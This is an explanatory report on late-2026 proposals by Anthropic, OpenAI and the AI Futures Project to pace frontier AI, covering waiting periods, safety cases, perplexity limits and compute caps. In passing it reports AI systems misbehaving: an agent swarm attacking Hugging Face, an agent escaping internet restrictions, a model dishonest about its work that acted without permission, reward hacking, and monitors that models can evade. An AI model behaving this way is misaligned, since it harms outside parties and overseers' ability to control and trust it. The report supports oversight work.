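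akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day. The copy has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Those who signed included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The count soon passed 1,200, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

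He also reproduced a tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The share was much larger among the best-known researchers. The joint request for the means to slow the field down is unlikely to be one company's marketing, because chief scientists of competing companies signed it.

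### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for the industry to start slowing down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. An equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

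The two reasons depend on each other. Misaligned agents become more dangerous as they become more capable, and a faster pace leaves less time to correct them before that happens. The claim about speed has some outside support. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV's site. The forecast about the botnet is Amodei's own judgement.

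Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so, while training and technical progress continue. He thinks slowing down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can work on it. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

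His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access close to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.
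3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking the problem of verifying compliance seriously.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on laws, which can take too long to pass. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, protect models better against theft, and restrict unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing.

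Anthropic's June proposal made its own slowdown depend on verified action by developers in several countries. The September plan begins with one company, extends to the democracies, and reaches China last, so it can start before there is a treaty. Embedded evaluators would also supply part of the verification that was missing in June, at least inside companies that let them in.

The drawback of the first two steps is that they leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is less than the year or two he hopes to gain. American companies probably couldn't gain that much time through restraint alone without giving up their lead, unless export controls and better security lengthened it.

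### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and notes that the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September advocated similar steps. He then outlines a federal law with five parts. Eli Lifland (2026) quotes much of the outline in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists the rest.

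1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks, including those from alignment, monitoring and security, each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. It would disclose serious incidents to the public and could share the most sensitive material with evaluators or regulators only.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, and also internal training or deployment, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.
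3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could be government staff or come from licensed private organisations, on the model of bank supervisors.
4. **A speed limit.** A newly trained frontier model could not help to make future models more capable until a waiting period had passed.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and attach safety and security requirements to each. It would block the training or deployment of any model that reached a threshold without meeting them.

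Applying the first two principles to internal use is important for overseeing self-improvement, because a law that covered only public releases would let a company use a new model in its own research for months before anyone outside had examined the model.

The fifth principle would use thresholds, as developers already do, but the state would make the decisions. Amodei suggests giving this role to CAISI, the AI safety body within the US standards agency NIST. CAISI could act against models that were too capable for their safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a research compute cap, which would limit the computing power a developer may spend on research that raises capability. Under his scheme, a developer with strong safeguards could continue, whereas a cap would slow every developer regardless of its precautions. However, his scheme would require CAISI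 to judge whether safeguards were good enough, which a cap would not.

Parts of this were already in a framework Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework called for independent tests in four areas, including automated AI research, and for a government power to block dangerous models. Those rules would have covered developers that trained models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hot Air objects that sample legislation from Anthropic uses the same computing threshold, which is only about 1 percent of what today's frontier models require. The objection is strong if a bill uses that threshold alone, but the financial conditions in the June framework would spare most smaller companies.

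Amodei also wants the federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied could still be sued for harm caused by its carelessness. In passages of the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that the country needs both regulation and liability, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic's private lobbying had been more cautious weeks earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, describes a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.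 After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state law. The November essay is much stronger on both points, but it gives no bill text or sponsor for the speed limit. It's unclear how much of the essay's proposal Anthropic will press for in Congress.

### How the waiting period would work

Anthropic has found it very hard to define when AI research has become too automated, and has repeatedly rewritten its own threshold. Amodei describes the same difficulty in the November essay. Companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to speed up calculations on their chips, and he sees no reason to forbid that. Full recursive self-improvement, however, would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". A law needs a line somewhere between the two, and he proposes to define it with a waiting period.

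Under the proposed waiting period, nobody could use a model significantly more capable than existing ones to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for 60 to 90 days after its training ends. The model could not, for example, be used to write their training code or design the experiments behind them. Staff could still test and study it, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for alignment, security and other safety work. Developers could presumably continue to use older models for capability research if their waiting periods had ended. The new model could be used the same way once its own period ended, though Amodei would allow a qualified agency to extend that period substantially.

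Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the rule for itself, which Amodei describes as an experiment.

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Newly trained models that advance the frontier |
| Barred | Using the model to make future frontier models more capable | The same |
| Still allowed | Probably narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work | Alignment, security and safety work |
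| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Who can change the length | A qualified government agency | Anthropic |

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs neutrons that would otherwise split more atoms. The waiting period similarly keeps the newest model out of the research loop for a while, so that people have time to understand it before it helps build the next one.

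The faster a developer can build models, the more the rule lengthens each cycle of self-improvement in relative terms. Suppose a model takes 150 days to build and its developer can't begin without help from the previous one. A 90-day wait extends the cycle to 240 days, which is 60 percent longer. If automation later cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait extends the cycle to 120 days, which is four times as long. However good the models became at research, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four full cycles a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 26.

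The actual delay would be shorter than this suggests, because people and older models would continue the work in the meantime. Lifland's group supports waiting periods but wants one longer than 60 to 90 days, which its modelling suggests would postpone fully automated AI research by only about two months.

The effect of the waiting period also depends on what counts as a "significantly" more capable model. Developers improve their models continually, and a developer that made many small improvements might never trigger the wait. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A workable law would probably have to compare each new model with the last one that completed a full waiting period, so that small gains couldn't add up without triggering a new wait.

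The exception for safety work creates another difficulty because it depends on a task's purpose, and one task can have several. When Claude found the setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it was doing routine maintenance but also helping to produce whatever those jobs were training. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work and has not said whether anyone outside the company checks the 14 days. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which work falls within the exception, but the evaluator would have little evidence without a log of what staff had used the new model for.

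### What Anthropic has done on its own

Amodei justifies acting before a law exists with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that if Anthropic shows a precaution is workable, rivals will come under pressure to copy it. His main evidence comes from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account, although OpenAI did match the commitment to embedded evaluators. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

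The delay to Anthropic's next model appears to be the biggest sacrifice among the November measures. Pretraining will start in January at the earliest instead of November, at least six weeks later than planned. Amodei says no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and improve the model's alignment, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

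Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October, which described a postponement of more than a month and gave protection against theft as the reason. This makes it more credible that the company moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company has seen the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when the preparations are good enough. Delaying pretraining also leaves the company free to continue its other research. Lifland therefore considers the six-week delay less significant than the 14-day rule would be if Anthropic kept that rule in force as AI research accelerated.

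Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it has improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that the company had released two new models on 9 November, one of them only to vetted organisations. A hold on releases protects the public from misuse, but it does little to slow self-improvement, which takes place inside the company. Anthropic could still have an unreleased model work on its successor once the 14 days were over.

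Moving staff affects research more directly. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from capability work to alignment and security, and plans to move more than 100 others. If LinkedIn's July figure of about 5,600 employees is roughly right, together they would be around 3 percent of the company, and presumably a larger share of its researchers. Freedom Bunker also lists risk assessments before more powerful training runs, which the company's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve, and isolated computing clusters for the most sensitive models. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

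Investors did not appear to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the newly listed stock on the same day. Even so, a company that announces a modest delay for safety need not expect its share price to collapse.

### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development for three reasons: he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

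This is hard to reconcile with the June proposal, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and expected to join one under the right conditions. The argument about authoritarian states applies to a pause by America alone, and is much weaker if China verifiably pauses too. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, his case has to rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence that developers can make it safe.

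According to Mowshowitz, the essay does not explain where that confidence comes from or how Amodei would discover that he was wrong. The promise to stop depends on how he would find out. As worded, the promise goes further than the two delays that Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. But the policy specifies conditions, while Amodei has not said what evidence would make Anthropic stop.

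## OpenAI's proposal: shared standards and proof of safety at each step

OpenAI wants developers to make their models more capable only as fast as they can show that those models are under control, whereas Anthropic's waiting period ends after a fixed number of days. OpenAI arrived at this position over about a year and has not yet said what the limits should be.

### From research goals to a policy on slowing down

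In autumn 2025, OpenAI set two research goals: an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Fortune, 2026). In a statement from late 2025, it wrote that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as systems capable of recursive self-improvement came closer. It called the risks of superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people, potentially catastrophic, and said that nobody should deploy one without being able to align and control it. OpenAI asked frontier developers to agree on safety principles and share their safety research, but it did not suggest any condition under which they should slow down.

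By June 2026, OpenAI saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, in the broad sense that AI was speeding up AI development. It said so in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a US federal law. OpenAI wanted the federal body CAISI to treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority and develop standards for independent technical assessments, so that policymakers could follow what was happening inside the companies. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could only recommend safeguards. According to an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI explicitly ruled out letting CAISI approve or block deployments, and it was unclear what should happen if an evaluation found a model too dangerous.

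A month later, Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a body that would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. This access would give governments a reason to join that a treaty containing only restrictions would not.

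### Pachocki's rule: no faster than confidence in safety allows

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published two posts about automated research. In one, the company described how much of the work its agents now did and stressed that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". In the other, an essay titled *An Alien Mind*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's internal results made him strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences and called for "extreme caution".

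His argument starts from how developers make these systems. They repeat a simple optimisation step many times on an enormous amount of computing power, rather than designing a model's abilities one by one, and then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. Each large training run is an experiment whose results sometimes surprise the developers, and the results become harder to interpret as models become more capable.

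Alignment therefore depends on generalisation, meaning whether a model applies the values it learned in training to new kinds of situations. Pachocki describes two main training methods, each with a weakness. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for instance, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways. Developers can also try to build on good values that a model picked up from its pretraining data. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal.

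Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. Without one, they can't establish in advance that a more capable model will be safe, so they have to observe how it behaves. He therefore considers the ability to check alignment arguably even more important than the alignment methods themselves. OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring the chain of thought, but judging by its evaluations, this is becoming less reliable. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress in general.

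He therefore concludes, "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety." He sees two ways to follow this rule and wants to use both. Developers can direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring and find ways to keep people involved in the research. They can also coordinate to slow down when they need time to build confidence.

Pachocki gives two reasons for not simply stopping. First, past advances in safety have come out of general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once models reasoned in text. Second, society will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI, by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents in real time. He calls this need for defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warns that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

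Pachocki wants to turn the companies' own frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In the meantime, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He adds that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed. This promise is looser than the one Anthropic withdrew in February, because he doesn't say what would make a slowdown necessary.

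OpenAI is meanwhile steering its research towards the process that worries Pachocki, and has given mathematics research a lower priority as a result. He believes this focus is the only way to stay at the frontier, but adds that greatly accelerating AI research is not necessarily what the field should collectively choose to do. Anthropic describes the same collective action problem.

How strict the rule is also depends on who judges the confidence. For now each developer judges its own, and commercial pressure may lead a company to become confident too soon. People's current role in the research doesn't provide much reassurance either, since they are involved partly because the agents can't yet manage without them. According to Fortune, more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over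 very little high-level planning. Once the agents can manage alone, keeping people involved would take a deliberate decision.

### Standards without a licensing scheme

Days after the essay, OpenAI asked Congress for binding national rules. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) describes rules for the most advanced systems that would cover testing standards, independent assessments, protection against hacking and incident reporting. OpenAI wanted Congress to act before adjourning in December and promised to support state laws until then. In June, it had wanted the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks.

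One of the requested rules would require written notice when a model gets around security controls. As The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out, OpenAI was asking for a legal duty to report the kind of problem it had just been having. The company also committed to slowing or stopping development where the risks were unacceptable, monitoring everything its models did throughout a task, and creating a framework for reporting misalignment incidents.

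National rules would not bind developers elsewhere, so OpenAI also called on the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes four things that the standards could cover:

- how to measure what AI systems can do
- how to evaluate progress towards recursive self-improvement
- how people should oversee automated research
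- how to report incidents, with common levels of severity and common thresholds for reporting

OpenAI reasoned that countries can't compare risks if each uses its own evaluations and definition of an incident. One developer might report an agent's escape from a test environment as a serious failure, while another might record it as a routine bug. Common severity levels would at least make the two reports comparable. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* adds that OpenAI wanted agreed baselines for how rigorous technical safeguards must be, and discussions that covered both open and closed models.

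In the same proposal, OpenAI said that full recursive self-improvement was not currently happening and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". Whether to proceed would depend on whether people could keep control and on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks. If AI advanced faster than people could understand or supervise it, they might lose practical control over its development. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 is compatible with this position only if people still direct the research, or if OpenAI has shown by then that they can safely stop.

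The standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or a need for official approval. A reporting threshold is therefore a weak trigger, because it obliges a company to report an incident but not to stop work. A shared measure of progress towards self-improvement would show when the process was speeding up, but governments would still have to decide separately how to respond. The absence of automatic requirements makes the proposal easier for companies and governments to accept. It also leaves a gap between the standards and Pachocki's mandated safety bars, because a bar that a developer must clear before continuing amounts to an approval requirement.

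OpenAI did not rule out stronger measures later. In a September post on AI policy, it said global standards should help determine "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that meant slower progress in capabilities. It also promised to start a voluntary effort with other frontier developers, with or without government support.

OpenAI suggested building on existing networks for the international work. The countries that NDTV Profit names include India, Japan, the UK, France and South Korea, but not China, and a worldwide slowdown would have to include Chinese developers. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into specifications that assessors can use, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards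 Authority for Frontier AI, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body would be an obvious place to agree on the measures that OpenAI's proposal needs.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI had already begun to tighten the safeguards on its own training in August, partly because its internal research was progressing rapidly, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, an agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Days later, it published guidelines for deciding when such training may go ahead.

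In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe, like those already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of capability brings complex, unprecedented behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour engineers apply to aircraft.

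#### Technical safeguards

The three technical layers are alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. The main worry is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. OpenAI suggests using agents to find and repair training tasks that encourage cheating, having people review the data as well, and adjusting the automated graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and should set specific blocking thresholds for this. The graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because if they scored it, the model could learn to leave out incriminating reasoning, and monitors would lose their best source of evidence.

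Containment is for cases in which alignment training has failed. OpenAI wants developers to strengthen the sandbox, the closed computing environment in which a model trains, and the research systems that host it. Developers should then have snapshots of the models in training attack both repeatedly, and fix any weaknesses the attacks reveal. The attacks should cover every service that a model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. OpenAI also wants records of what agents do kept in storage that nobody can edit, so that an agent can't hide what it did and an employee can't alter the evidence by accident.

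Monitoring should have high recall, meaning it misses very few cases of misbehaviour, even if it raises some false alarms. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert by its deadline. This guards against alerts going unseen while everyone is asleep, but once somebody acknowledges an alert, people again decide whether to stop the run. The monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour, so a new kind might not raise an alert.

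#### Operational guidelines

After the training team writes its safety case, a member of another team writes a dissent report. According to Bu, this person looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. This is a useful precaution because people who want to start a run have trouble seeing the flaws in their reasons for it.

Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check the claims in them. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for immediately pausing every affected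 run if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder for a majority to convince itself to go ahead. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI, and some are also responsible for the research that a veto would delay. An outside auditor could report that a case was weak, but doesn't appear to be able to stop the run.

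#### Investigation of incidents

After a serious misalignment incident, researchers should look for the cause in the model's training as well as fix the safeguard that failed. OpenAI suggests two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. In resampling, they run the model from the same point many times to see how often it repeats the behaviour. These tests can distinguish a rare accident from a tendency created by training, which is much more worrying in a model that might help train its successor.

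Staff should receive regular updates during the investigation and be able to request the raw records and samples of the misaligned model's output. OpenAI would notify any affected outsiders as soon as possible. After the investigation, OpenAI would publish the findings, a review of what went wrong and the changes it had made. Other developers could learn from the incident, and outsiders could compare OpenAI's explanation with its later behaviour.

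#### How the guidelines apply to self-improvement

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A model could therefore be trained under a careful safety case and then spend months working on its successor outside the scope of that case.

OpenAI partly filled this gap in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and said a model needs a safety review to advance to each stage. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes or contact agents they are not supposed to reach. The safety reviews assess whether a model is safe enough to use, but OpenAI sets no separate limit on how much research an approved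 model may do on the next model.

Some evidence suggests that the reviews can change decisions. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra but cancelled its release in September after tests showed that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base. Mowshowitz did not know whether the training guidelines would be enough, but thought that OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully implemented them.

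### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Guidelines for training runs apply to one developer at a time. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed a limit for the whole industry. Developers would agree on a level of capability that none of them would exceed until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit and what they would need before passing it.

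Pachocki would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. He chose perplexity partly because his greatest fear about self-improvement is that the decisive change could come from one part of the research, the search for better pretraining algorithms. Most discussion instead concerns how much of the research AI performs. He had seen a similar jump in mathematics, where OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year and one upgrade suddenly produced a stream of important results. He thinks the same could happen to pretraining as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring are unlikely to improve fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

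A limit on the finished model would apply however the developer had made it, so nobody would have to establish whether people or AI had found the better algorithm. Anthropic has had a lot of trouble with that question in its own threshold. The limit would also catch gains that a cap on research compute would miss. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, so a measure of computing power alone would not show it.

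Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's measure, the logarithm of perplexity, falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's models had recently gone below 0.8. He wants developers to have shared rules for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range by the time they first use one, but developers' scores are not directly comparable.

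Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made successive limits part of the company's general position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, gives the same reason for building AI and for limiting it, which is that AI should increase people's power over their own lives and leave them in control of the future. Altman and Brockman put forward two principles for shared industry standards:

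1. **Limits relative to people.** Developers should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people themselves become more capable.
2. **A safety demonstration at each threshold.** Before a developer takes its models past an agreed level of capability, it should have to show that it has adequate safeguards.

The proposed limits on AI's abilities relative to people's go beyond anything in Pachocki's September essay. He wanted to slow down because alignment and monitoring were unfinished. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, so a developer with excellent safeguards might still have to stop. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, and say that OpenAI would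 rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

The safety demonstration is closer to practical use. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show monitorability, meaning that monitors can reliably spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI chose this requirement because its models have become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. A company would have to reverse that trend or find another way to watch its models before continuing.

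OpenAI said it wanted shared standards so that developers would not fall behind for being careful. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable rules.

OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade press report. Altman called the limit relative to people a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. One missing detail is how to measure the distance between AI and people. A perplexity score can rank models, but OpenAI has not tied any score to a level of ability relative to people. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which capabilities would emerge at which score. Developers might therefore set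 a limit that seemed safe and learn only after training that it was too high.

### Evidence of safety or elapsed time

OpenAI published its post a few hours after Amodei proposed his waiting period. Both companies want developers to hold back at an agreed point, but they disagree on what developers should hold back and on the grounds for resuming.

| | OpenAI's successive limits | Amodei's waiting period |
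|---|---|---|
| Starts when | A developer is about to take its models past an agreed level of capability | Training of a significantly more capable model ends |
| Holds back | Models beyond that level | Use of the new model to make future models more capable |
| Ends when | The developer has shown adequate safeguards, starting with monitorability | 60 to 90 days have passed, unless an agency extends the period |
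| Still undefined | The levels, the proof, and who would judge and enforce it | What counts as "significantly" more capable |

Suppose a developer trains a model whose reasoning its monitors can no longer follow. Under the waiting period alone, unless an agency intervened, that model could start work on its successor after 90 days at most, even if monitoring had not improved. Under OpenAI's proposal, if the next model would cross an agreed limit, the developer could not build it until monitoring had recovered, which might take years. But if monitoring worked well, OpenAI's rule might cause no delay, and outsiders would get no extra time to study the new model before it started work.

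OpenAI's rule gives developers a direct incentive to do safety research, because those with better monitors can move to the next step sooner. However, it doesn't stop a company from using a model just below the limit for research. The company could collect better algorithms while it waited and apply them all at once when the limit rose, so the next step might be unusually large.

The companies' proposals differ less than their triggers do, since Amodei, like OpenAI, wants safety requirements at capability thresholds. But he wants a government agency to enforce them, while OpenAI has left enforcement open.

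The waiting period is much easier to check than a safety demonstration. An evaluator needs to know when training ended and what staff have used the model for since then. To judge a safety demonstration, the evaluator must decide whether an argument about a poorly understood system is good enough, and OpenAI admits that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A law could require both, so that the waiting period guarantees some time to gather evidence and the safety demonstration determines whether the wait may end. Amodei's proposal comes close to this by letting an agency extend the period, but he has not specified what evidence the agency should require.

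## The case that the developers' proposals are too weak

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to slow AI research now, before any model fails a safety test or crosses a threshold. Its researchers think it is too early to rely on safety cases. They would start by limiting the computing power that developers use to make models more capable. Other critics think a company that sees these dangers should stop, whatever its rivals do.

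### How a research compute cap would work

The group published its first ideas in August, a week after the employees' letter. *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary halt, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. In the second, at least 70 percent would go to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. In the third, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. In the fourth and most ambitious, outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would cap it, for example at a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

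By November the group had developed the second option into a research compute cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that a company first log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on which type of chip. Because newer chips do more work in an hour, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them. A cap can then limit the share of compute that goes to capability research, and the company can sell the rest to customers or use it for safety work.

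Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

| Use of computing power | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research that raises capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1 or 2 percent is customer traffic that the company later trains on, which would also count towards the cap.

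Larsen and Dean define capability research as any job that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It covers experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of these. This is stricter than the waiting period's exception for safety work, because a task with both purposes would use up part of the allowance. But safety research that also makes models more capable would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same few chips. Larsen and Dean admit that there are many borderline cases, but think the exact definition matters little as long as exempt work can't produce large gains in capability.

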